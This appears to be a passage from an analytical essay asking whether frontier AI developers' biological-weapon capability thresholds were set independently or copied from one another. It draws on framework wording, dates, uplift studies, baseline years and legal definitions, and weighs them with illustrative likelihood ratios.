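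Meta (2025) had published that framework ten weeks earlier, so we can check what "informed in part" meant. Meta included a risk only if it was plausible, catastrophic, net new (impossible with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI used all four criteria, including the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable", but softened "catastrophic" to "severe" and added that the risk must be measurable. Since "informed in part" described this much borrowing, vaguer credits elsewhere might also reflect a lot of it.

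The criteria affect which thresholds exist. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying it didn't meet them. Meta's text therefore had some influence on which dangers OpenAI has thresholds for, even if OpenAI borrowed none of Meta's thresholds. OpenAI credited the threat models behind its thresholds (its accounts of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm) only to its own risk assessment, its teams and outside experts.

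In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It wrote that its approach owes something to "industry best practices" and to METR, which it credited with first proposing Responsible Scaling Policies. OpenAI had declined to use that name in 2023 but now acknowledged the idea, though it credited a nonprofit rather than the competitor that claims to have inspired OpenAI. A company showing regulators that it complies also has an obvious reason to mention best practices, and OpenAI listed international and American risk-management standards alongside METR. It used the phrase "OpenAI's own approach" for the Preparedness Framework. The new document keeps the 2025 biological threshold for novices, so the credit to METR doesn't reflect a change in that threshold.

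### Google DeepMind and Meta

All four versions of Google's framework have a similar footnote. In the first, from May 2024, Google DeepMind described its work as "informed by the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling" and linked to British government guidance, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. It added the Frontier Model Forum in February 2025, and version 3.1, from April 2026, still cites all five.

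In its 2024 acknowledgements, Google DeepMind thanked METR for contributing its expertise. In 2025 it thanked seven organisations for their input, including METR, the UK AI Safety Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Version 3.1 has no acknowledgements, so outsiders can no longer tell who was consulted.

Nearly all of these accounts mention METR, which says it introduced the concept of frontier safety policies in 2023. OpenAI credits METR with proposing the idea, and Google DeepMind credits it with direct help. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had also given early access to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began, to test whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources. Some of the likeness between Anthropic's framework and its rivals' could therefore come from METR's influence, with no copying between companies. We can't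 distinguish METR's influence from copying using these credits, because Google DeepMind cites METR and Anthropic in the same footnote.

Google DeepMind has also explained that it derives thresholds by identifying the main paths through which a model could lead to severe harm, then finding the minimum abilities a model would need. The 2024 version of its framework gives a short rationale for each threshold. The rationale for the threshold on helping amateurs is that many biological threats are out of reach of non-experts because they don't know which agents are harmful or how to obtain and misuse them, and a model could fill those gaps. Google DeepMind does not explain which paths its staff considered, or why they settled on non-experts rather than, say, trained technicians.

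The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run additional copies of themselves. The company removed it in February 2025 and explained in a footnote that a new section on misaligned models now covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its threat models suggested that such an ability required no heightened safeguards on deployment. This is better evidence of an assessment than a general description of method, because the company gave a reason for reversing an earlier choice.

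In its 2025 framework, Meta distinguished its approach from its competitors', observing that some thresholds "have been defined in terms of a particular capability" and presenting its own "outcomes-led approach" as an alternative. Meta starts with a catastrophe it wants to prevent, maps the ways a model could bring it about, and sets its critical threshold where a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. It described workshops with internal and external experts but withheld the detailed steps of its threat scenarios, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency and security. It also tied the framework to the Seoul commitments.

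In the opening pages of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its framework, Meta again credits exercises with experts and names no other developer. But it also promises to explain "how we'll confirm internally and demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient, which is nearly identical to "how we'll confirm internally and show externally" in OpenAI's 2025 framework. Meta may therefore have read OpenAI's framework closely, even though it doesn't mention OpenAI in those pages.

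### How much the testimony proves

The developers' credits to earlier work are enough to rule out strict independence. OpenAI had considered Responsible Scaling Policies before it published a threshold, Google DeepMind cited both earlier frameworks in its first, and Meta knew of the thresholds it chose to depart from. Six matching thresholds therefore can't count as six separate judgments. How much less they should count depends on whether the later companies reassessed what they had read, and the companies say almost nothing about that. Most of the credits are for the general idea of a framework, and the specific ones are for reports and selection criteria, not for any particular capability threshold.

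Each company also has a reason to describe its thresholds' origins as it does. Anthropic benefits from having led, and it made that claim while replacing some of its own commitments with ones it considered more realistic, when evidence that the policy had done some good would have been especially welcome. Followers benefit from seeming to have used their own judgment, though sometimes they also want to have led. Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) that he hoped "everyone will do some form of this" and that it could be a model for regulation. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind wrote in a 2025 post, reproduced by DevX, that Google was "the first major tech company" with an explicit framework for extreme risks, which is true only if Anthropic and OpenAI are not counted as major tech companies.

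Likelihood ratios help to compare these statements as evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95% of companies that derived a threshold themselves would say they had used threat modelling, and so would 80% of companies that borrowed one. The statement would then favour derivation by only about 1.2 to 1. OpenAI's credit to Meta is much more informative, since a company that hadn't used a competitor's criteria would have almost no reason to say that it had. Similarly, Anthropic's admission about consensus deserves more trust than its claim of influence, because the admission didn't make Anthropic look better.

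Developers may also have influenced one another privately, without public credit. In 2023 OpenAI reported starting a working group within the Frontier Model Forum where AI companies could confidentially share information about dangerous capabilities, including test results related to chemical and biological weapons. The Forum drew on its own experts for its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), and Google DeepMind uses information from industry forums when it reviews its framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI thanked "industry peers" for contributing insights. If two companies set similar thresholds because one had privately shown the other a test result, both could truthfully say that they had acted on evidence, and an outsider would count the same result twice.

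### Records that would settle it

The companies' procedures imply that some useful records exist. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a team proposing a change to the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against it, and the company promised to document the decision. Since 2025 its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, has been responsible for approving the threat models. Google DeepMind assesses its framework at least once a year and submits the assessment to its governance bodies. Meta has the full threat scenarios that it chose not to publish.

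Dated threat models would probably help most. If OpenAI had a memo from the summer of 2023 that identified people with basic biology training as the main concern, it couldn't have taken the idea from Anthropic's September policy, although both companies might have got it from METR or from the same biologists. A memo from that November would be much weaker evidence, because staff can write a threat model to justify a threshold they have already chosen. Lists of the experts each company consulted, and its correspondence with METR and the Forum, would help identify a common source.

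Drafts would show what developers started from when they wrote their thresholds. Two thresholds may end up with the same wording even if one began as a list of possible attacks and the other as a sentence written by a rival developer.

Minutes would be most useful if they recorded the alternatives a team rejected. A team that assessed the risk itself should have considered other attackers, such as a PhD biologist or someone with no scientific training, and had reasons for rejecting them. Reasons about danger, such as that very few PhD biologists would want to build a weapon, would point to independent judgment. A reason like "Anthropic knows more about this than we do" would point to deference, and one like "nobody else sets it that low" would point to imitation.

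Missing meeting minutes wouldn't prove much about how a developer chose its thresholds. Madry's team at OpenAI had four people, including him, when the company published its first framework, and a group that small can settle a question without writing anything down. People can also absorb a rival's threshold before they begin their own analysis. Even honest, complete records would then make the result look independent.

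The first thresholds may be the hardest to trace. OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group in the same document that set its original thresholds, so the rule requiring evidence for and against a change did not cover them. Any record of those choices is more likely to be in emails and old drafts. The outside checks that companies have promised cover other subjects. OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for audits of its test results and safeguards, and Anthropic's new external reviewers will examine its reports on the risks of current models.

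## Thresholds written before the evidence

Outsiders can't see the memos and drafts that would settle where a threshold came from, but they can compare dates. If a company set a threshold before anyone had tested whether models give the kind of help it describes, the company can't have based it on test results and may have borrowed it instead. For biological weapons, the dates are weaker evidence of borrowing than they first appear.

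### Which came first

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It would strengthen its safeguards if access to a model substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, whether by spreading dangerous abilities, lowering costs or enabling new kinds of attack. The threshold covered any attacker, although Anthropic expected non-state attackers to benefit first. Of the six developers in the Forum's comparison, OpenAI was the first to write a threshold specifically about people with little training, in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, Anthropic in October 2024, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in early 2025.

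The most relevant tests are uplift studies, in which some people work with a language model and others have only the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of experts play malicious attackers, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans made with and without a model. RAND announced the study on 25 January in the newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published on 31 January, reported that GPT-4 improved biology experts' answers by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25 on a ten-point accuracy scale. Neither gain was statistically significant.

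OpenAI called RAND's study the only existing data point on whether models offer anything the internet doesn't. It evidently didn't count its own 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with search engines, which it cited only to show that models could be made to share dangerous information.

Both studies were about written plans and answers, and Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that their reassuring conclusions might therefore be overstated. When OpenAI later arranged further tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the laboratory wrote that nobody had yet assessed how the newest models could lower the barrier for non-experts. The laboratory studies that came next were small or short. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the first large one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the same month, Zhang (2026) reported a large study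 of biology problems solved at a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

| Date | Threshold | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic: any substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI: help for anyone with basic training | |
| January 2024 | | Mouton and colleagues: attack plans; OpenAI: written answers |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind: help for amateurs | |
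| October 2024 | Anthropic: help for people with basic technical backgrounds | |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: help for novices | |
| February 2026 | | Hong and colleagues: laboratory work; Zhang: computer tasks |

If any controlled study counts as evidence, only OpenAI wrote its threshold before there was any, and only by weeks. OpenAI's own study had a hundred vetted participants and a special version of GPT-4, so it was probably well under way when the framework came out, and OpenAI may already have known some of the results. If only large laboratory studies count, all six companies wrote their thresholds before the evidence. So the dates do little to distinguish companies that assessed the risk from companies that copied.

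(Anyone dating the evidence should be careful with one list in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Anterola and colleagues put RAND's result beside GPT-4o, which OpenAI released months after RAND had published.)

### Two questions that need different evidence

A company that sets a threshold has to decide what ability would be dangerous, and later whether a particular model has it. Analysts can settle the first question in advance because the answer depends on the threat. For biological weapons, for example, they ask who might want one, what stops them now, and what kind of help would remove the obstacle. Only tests can show whether a model provides that help.

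In an appendix to its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to start with threat models that identified the likely attackers and their methods. It would then define the improvements in capability that would make the risk unacceptable, and finally use tests to find warning signs of those capabilities.

Companies write thresholds early on purpose. An if-then commitment is a company's promise to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reaches some level of ability, and it is most useful if the company makes it before any model gets there. In 2026, Anthropic described its policy as an answer to risks "that are not present at the time the policy is written". The 2023 version called this "building the airplane while flying it", and committed the company to defining each new safety level before it trained models at the level below.

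The first developer to publish thresholds would do so before the evidence was available, whether it had thought hard about the danger or written down its staff's first guess. The early date is about equally probable either way, so it does little to show which happened.

An early threshold can still be in the wrong place. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that there were "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer", including which threat models were right and how much extra risk would matter. If informed people disagreed then about who the dangerous attacker was, six companies working separately should have produced more varied thresholds by early 2025 than they did, unless something had settled the disagreement. RAND's and OpenAI's studies could hardly have settled it, since they were mostly about what existing models could do. But Anthropic didn't say how many people doubted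 that non-experts were the main worry, and the disagreements may have been mostly about finer points, such as which pathogens to consider.

### What a follower could have added

Followers had more information. By early 2025, a company could read three rivals' thresholds for non-experts and the two studies from January 2024. If it had also done its own threat analysis, it should usually have had something to add, such as another type of attacker or the obstacle it thought mattered most. A follower that matches its rivals' threshold without giving reasons seems more likely to have copied it.

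Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of companies that did their own analysis would publish a reason for choosing non-experts, compared with 25% of companies that borrowed the threshold. Failure to publish a reason would then favour borrowing by 2.5 to 1. A published reason would favour separate analysis by only 2.8 to 1, because a company could write a plausible sentence about non-experts lacking knowledge without ever analysing the danger.

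Anthropic led other developers on frameworks but followed them on this threshold. In its October 2024 policy, it justified the threshold by saying that the ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. It attributed its choice of categories to commissioned research reports, experts, forecasters, public research, internal discussions and conversations with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

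The best evidence that Anthropic worked the threshold out for itself is an announcement from September 2023, three months before OpenAI had published anything about people with basic training. Anthropic said it would determine its biological threat models through a written report and a series of workshops with biosecurity experts. A threshold about non-experts is a natural result of such a process. Anthropic can't have invented the process afterwards to justify a copied threshold, though it could have read OpenAI's threshold before the process ended.

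The other followers' silence is harder to interpret than the invented ratio suggests. Careful companies have a reason to keep threat analysis private, because it amounts to a list of promising ways to attack. In 2023 Anthropic withheld its first biological analysis for the time being, but planned to share what was useful and safe with "parties facing similar deployment decisions", which presumably included rival developers. A rival that received the analysis and found it convincing could have set a similar threshold for good reasons without publishing them.

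### What the biology tests have shown

A company that reached its threshold by its own judgment should be willing to change it when relevant evidence arrives, while an imitator would have little reason to change it until its rivals did. Dates are therefore only half of the test, and the other half depends on what evidence has arrived since 2024 and what it was evidence of.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and a similar share came from scientific or technical fields, so they resembled the attacker described in Anthropic's threshold. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a benign one used in research. Half could use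 the internet, and the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody told participants which materials to use.

The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

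The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7% to about 12%. A non-significant result was about 1.5 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the odds, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms.

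Other parts of the trial suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more people reached the step with models than without them. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have cut novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The researchers also warned against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and newer models and tools might help more.

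Zhang found something very different when the tasks were done at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Both results could easily be right, because answering a hard question about a protocol and carrying it out by hand are different skills. But a company deciding whether its model "significantly" helps a novice could cite either study.

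Anthropic described the same difficulty in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic didn't name the trial, but it may have meant the one Hong and colleagues had published six days earlier, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund. If several Forum members change their thresholds in the same way because of that trial, it will be a common cause of the similarity.

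The companies have drawn different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 that OpenAI took with ChatGPT agent, but Google DeepMind judged that November that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached its threshold. The models differ, and Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so these judgments could all be correct. Still, the companies agree more about which attacker to guard against than about when precautions become necessary.

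Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' wording with a number but couldn't do so for biology. They calculate risk by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm it does. For cyberattacks, analysts can check each quantity against breach reports and simulated networks. For biological weapons, experts can estimate the quantities but can't test the estimates against events, because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times.

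The chance of success is also hard to infer from the available tests. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an attacker has an 80% chance of finding the right information and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all the other stages. A model that raised the first chance to 100% would raise the overall chance only from 0.08% to 0.1%. Most existing tests measure information and design, but the main barriers are obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it. The researchers note that these barriers are weakening as laboratory automation improves, and that a single chain of stages understates the risk because attackers can often choose between several ways of obtaining or spreading a pathogen.

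They concluded that no single biological test covers the whole chain, still leaves room for models to improve, and is accepted by the wider research community. They could describe the evidence that would justify a numerical minimum, but that evidence doesn't exist yet.

### Whether the thresholds moved

A null result like the one Hong and colleagues reported is mainly evidence about whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed the threshold, and much weaker evidence about where the threshold should be. The threshold is based on the claim that a model would be dangerous if it significantly helped people with basic training. That claim could be true even if no existing model helps them at all. A company that kept its threshold after the trial was therefore not ignoring the evidence.

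Some findings could reasonably change a threshold. If novices nearly always fail at laboratory work with or without a model, the people models make dangerous might be those with some laboratory training. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, although the experts also had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. A trial could also help a company decide how much help is "significant". OpenAI wrote in January 2024 that researchers still needed to work out what size of effect would be meaningful, and its 2025 threshold for novices still doesn't specify one.

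Anthropic's wording has barely changed. The October 2024 threshold covered helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.4, from July 2026, kept the same kind of attacker, the example of an undergraduate degree and the word "significantly", but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Both changes narrow the threshold, and neither has much to do with how much models help novices. They probably date from the February 2026 rewrite, since Anthropic's summaries of the four later updates list no change to this threshold.

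Anthropic has changed its testing rules much more than its threshold. In 2024 it promised regular assessments, with set triggers for when a model needed full testing. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, so an ambiguous trial was no reason to remove safeguards. The 2026 policy no longer specifies in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic doesn't think it can yet say. Changing the method while mostly keeping the threshold is a sensible response to ambiguous tests. It is also what we would expect if Anthropic had taken the threshold from someone else and never reconsidered it, so the stable wording doesn't help much in telling independent judgment from imitation.

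Until May 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In the document accompanying Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic conceded that, read literally, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind, but said that this reading missed the risks it cared about. It rewrote the threshold weeks later. A model now has to stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is a more demanding test, but the weapon only has to be about as damaging as COVID-19.

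A critic could say that Anthropic changed the threshold because its models had already crossed it, and a defender could say that it had learned how little the phrase "significant help" ruled out. Either way, Anthropic was reacting to its own models and wording, which is decent evidence that it sets this threshold independently. It has never had the same pressure to rewrite the non-expert threshold it shares with its rivals, because it already applies the safeguards that crossing that threshold would require.

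## Identical choices that could have gone otherwise

The details of a threshold, especially those the company had no strong reason to choose, can be better evidence of where it came from than whether the company keeps it. Two developers may both worry about biological weapons simply because the worry is justified. But if both measured uplift against the tools of 2021, and nothing made 2021 a better baseline than 2020 or 2022, we should suspect that one had read the other's threshold.

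### Why shared mistakes are telling

Examiners who suspect cheating look at wrong answers for the same reason. Two students who know the material will give the same right answers without copying, but there are usually several ways to be wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of honest students choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question, 15% choose a tempting wrong one and 1% choose a particular silly one, while a cheat reproduces a neighbour's answer 90% of the time. A shared right answer then favours copying by only 1.1 to 1, a shared tempting answer by 6 to 1, and a shared silly answer by 90 to 1.

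Editors of ancient texts use similar reasoning to work out how manuscripts are related. A correct line in two manuscripts doesn't connect them, because both scribes may have preserved what the author wrote. If both manuscripts lack the same line, either one scribe copied the other or both copied an older manuscript, possibly lost, that already lacked it. Editors discount mistakes that scribes make easily, such as skipping from one occurrence of a word to the next, because two scribes could make them independently.

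Like a mistake, a baseline year could easily have been different, so a match needs an explanation, even though a baseline year can't be a mistake in quite this sense.

Suppose that ten baseline years are equally plausible, so two developers writing independently would choose the same year with probability 0.1. Suppose also that a developer copying a rival's threshold would keep the rival's year with probability 0.9. A match is then nine times as likely under copying as under independence, and a mismatch is nine times as likely under independence as under copying.

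The strength of the evidence from a matching year depends on how often independent developers would choose that year and how often copiers would change it. If 60% of independent developers would choose 2023 for some obvious reason and 90% of copiers would keep it, a match favours copying by only 1.5 to 1. If 10% of independent developers would choose 2023 and copiers changed the year half the time, a match would favour copying by 5 to 1, but a mismatch would favour independence by only 1.8 to 1. It seems realistic that copiers would change the year that often, because a year is easy to change and an obvious thing to reconsider. Matches on arbitrary details are therefore usually stronger evidence than mismatches.

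### Baseline years and numerical triggers

Developers measure biological uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. In the wordings that the Frontier Model Forum reprinted, Anthropic used "2023-level online resources" and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was currently available. In METR's excerpt, Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

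OpenAI and Anthropic chose different baseline years, though whichever wrote later could have used the other's. This is some evidence that they drafted separately. There are perhaps five serious candidates for the baseline (2021, 2022, 2023, current tools, and no generative AI), so independent developers would differ about 80% of the time. If copiers would change the baseline half the time, the mismatch favours independence by 1.6 to 1.

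The developers probably had reasons for the years they chose. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a 2021 baseline, much like Google DeepMind's, describes a world before popular chatbots. The choice of year also affects how a new model is judged. A model no better than a good 2023 chatbot might still give a novice meaningful help by OpenAI's standard, but it would add little by Anthropic's if "online resources" included chatbots.

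Anthropic's July 2026 policy no longer states a baseline for its non-expert threshold. It still uses the year 2023, but to refer to something different. A footnote to the threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a baseline world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic seems to have its own reasons for using 2023, which would be less likely if it had borrowed the baseline from a rival.

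OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed year as the baseline for judging new models, but they could easily have thought of this separately, because there is a good argument for it. If a company instead compares each model with current tools, and those tools keep improving, each new model may seem to add only a little danger even as the absolute danger grows. The Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost", although it also warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible and treats the right baseline as an open question.

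Numerical triggers for AI research differ much more. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's current threshold requires either that its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress runs at double the rate expected without much help from AI and double the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations. In the second case, automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause.

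In Anthropic's illustration, ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power (more hardware combined with better algorithms) by 9 in a year. Doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, while five times the rate would multiply it by 9^5, about 59,000. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI measures progress in model generations and requires the faster pace to last only several months. Still, it is hard to see how one company could have got its figure from the other.

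Other companies have numbers that no rival shares. Magic's cyber threshold, as METR quotes it, includes a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. It also includes one that gives a talented computer-science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allowed the company to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and was dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI's numbers limit a model's behavior rather than its abilities, so they aren't strictly capability thresholds. xAI may also have borrowed the 1 in 20 figure from the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

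Different numbers show that the companies did some of their own drafting, but not that they did their own research, since people who each made up a number would also disagree. OpenAI explains that a major acceleration could outpace its oversight, but not why it sets the threshold at five times. Anthropic has at least described trying to make its number usable. In July it wrote that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". It also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

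An analyst who compares enough numbers will probably find some that match by chance. Anthropic defines "competitive costs" as within a factor of 5, and OpenAI's trigger is progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, but these numbers measure different things and the match is surely a coincidence. An analyst who compares ten pairs of numbers, each with a 10% chance of matching, has a 65% chance of finding at least one match. Analysts should therefore decide which details to compare before looking for matches, or at least report how many comparisons found no match.

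### Undergraduates and severity labels

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all have a threshold for attackers with basic technical training. This match is stronger evidence of imitation if there were many other kinds of attacker they could reasonably have chosen.

The Forum distinguishes three backgrounds: no scientific training, general scientific or technical training, and advanced biology degrees. If independent developers were equally likely to choose any of them, a match would favour copying by 2.7 to 1. But developers have obvious reasons to choose the middle group. Far more people have some technical training than have a biology doctorate, and they need less help than people with no training. Undergraduates are also easy to recruit for experiments. If 60% of independent developers would choose the middle group, a match on it favours copying by only 1.5 to 1.

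Developers also use undergraduates as a reference point for skill outside biology. Amazon's cyber threshold, as excerpted by METR, gives an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations as an example of moderate skill, and Magic refers to a computer-science undergraduate. This suggests that developers choose undergraduates out of habit when they need a familiar level of skill, which makes any particular match less surprising.

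A more specific match is between OpenAI and G42, an Emirati AI company. G42's biological threshold covers an individual "with only introductory biology experience", and OpenAI's 2023 framework similarly refers to an introductory biology course. Fewer developers working independently would choose introductory biology than a general technical background, so this match is better evidence of a connection, though it could result from either borrowing or a shared adviser.

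Similar severity labels are weak evidence of imitation. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical, and Microsoft used the same four labels in 2025. Meta used moderate, high and critical. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a cybersecurity standard for rating software flaws, has used low, medium, high and critical since 2015, so any technology company might adopt that scale without having read a rival's framework. Microsoft's choice is slight evidence of imitation, though, because the company rates flaws in its own software as low, moderate, important or critical and didn't use that scale for AI. It had also been reviewing model releases jointly with OpenAI.

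Microsoft also attached its labels to the same attackers as OpenAI had in 2023. For known weapons, Medium is for experts, High for people with some training and Critical for the unskilled. Microsoft had less choice here than it seems, because both companies reserve Low for models that add little or nothing. That leaves three labels for three attackers, and only one way to assign them in order without putting two on the same label. If Low had also been available, there would have been four ways, and a one-in-four chance of matching at random.

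Labels can also change while the thresholds stay the same. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI replaced High and Critical with Tier 2 and Tier 3 but kept the same biological descriptions.

The nearest thing to a shared mistake in the frameworks is a sentence about risk tiers. In June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) described how the company decides whether to accept a risk: "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". The framework doesn't define any risk tiers. OpenAI had published the same sentence the month before, in a document that defines tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control.

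The EU's Code of Practice calls for tiers from signatories, which gives both companies a reason to mention tiers, but not ones that don't exist. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 2% of companies writing from scratch would refer to missing tiers, compared with 20% of companies adapting a text written for a framework that had them. The slip would then be ten times as likely in an adapted text. As with manuscripts, both companies may have used a lost original, such as a law firm's template. Whatever the source, xAI adopted a procedure, not a threshold. It had already dropped its own numerical criteria, so it had no published tiers or numbers to apply the procedure to.

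### Fifty deaths or one billion dollars

OpenAI and xAI have also used the same numbers to define catastrophe. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had used 50 people and $1 billion five months earlier. Nobody has shown that 50 is a better threshold than 40 or 75, so the match looks like strong evidence that OpenAI copied xAI.

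The match between OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks comes from California's SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of three kinds of conduct. xAI quoted this definition in a footnote, and OpenAI wrote that it had designed its document to meet Californian and European requirements. Once an outsider knows this, the match is about as probable whether or not OpenAI had read xAI's framework, so it is no longer evidence that one copied the other.

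OpenAI's version differs slightly from the law's. It mentions "fatalities" but not serious injuries, though it presents the figures as examples of severe harm, not a complete definition. If another company later referred to 50 fatalities without mentioning injuries, that would suggest it had worked from OpenAI's document rather than the statute.

The companies' own figures were much further apart. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI has kept that definition and acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. xAI's February 2025 draft (xAI, 2025) focused on risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the company kept those figures in August. Anthropic's policy gives no figure and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while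 separate compliance documents cover statutory definitions.

| Date | Document | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | xAI's draft | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Mid-2025 | California's bill | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
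| September 2025 | California's amended bill | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| December 2025 | xAI's framework, quoting California | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's governance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| June 2026 | xAI's framework | No figure | No figure |

Legislators changed their number too. The figure was more than 100 people in a California State Assembly analysis from mid-2025 and more than 50 in a later analysis from September. No new finding about AI obviously explains the change. New York's original law used 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses more than 50 people,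 more than $1 billion and the same three kinds of conduct as California's law, in almost the same words. New York replaced its number with California's, which makes compliance simpler for companies but doesn't add an independent judgment about where the line should be.

The earlier pair of figures is harder to trace. xAI's 100 deaths and $1 billion match the numbers in California's bill that summer and in New York's original law, and none of the documents cites a source for them. Separate drafters would often choose such round numbers. The figures were still in use in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposed a model liability bill that would apply after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

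### Two numbers with known origins

Regulators in other fields have copied numbers whose origins we know, so we can also ask whether later research justified them.

Many central banks aim for 2% inflation, which was the top of New Zealand's original target range. In 1988 New Zealand's finance minister, Roger Douglas, said in a television interview that he wanted inflation of around 0 to 1%. Officials turned this into a target range of 0 to 2%, partly because price indices tend to overstate inflation, and the range became official in 1990. Canada announced in 1991 that it would bring inflation down to 2% by the end of 1995. Sweden chose 2% in 1993, the US Federal Reserve in 2012 and the Bank of Japan in 2013.

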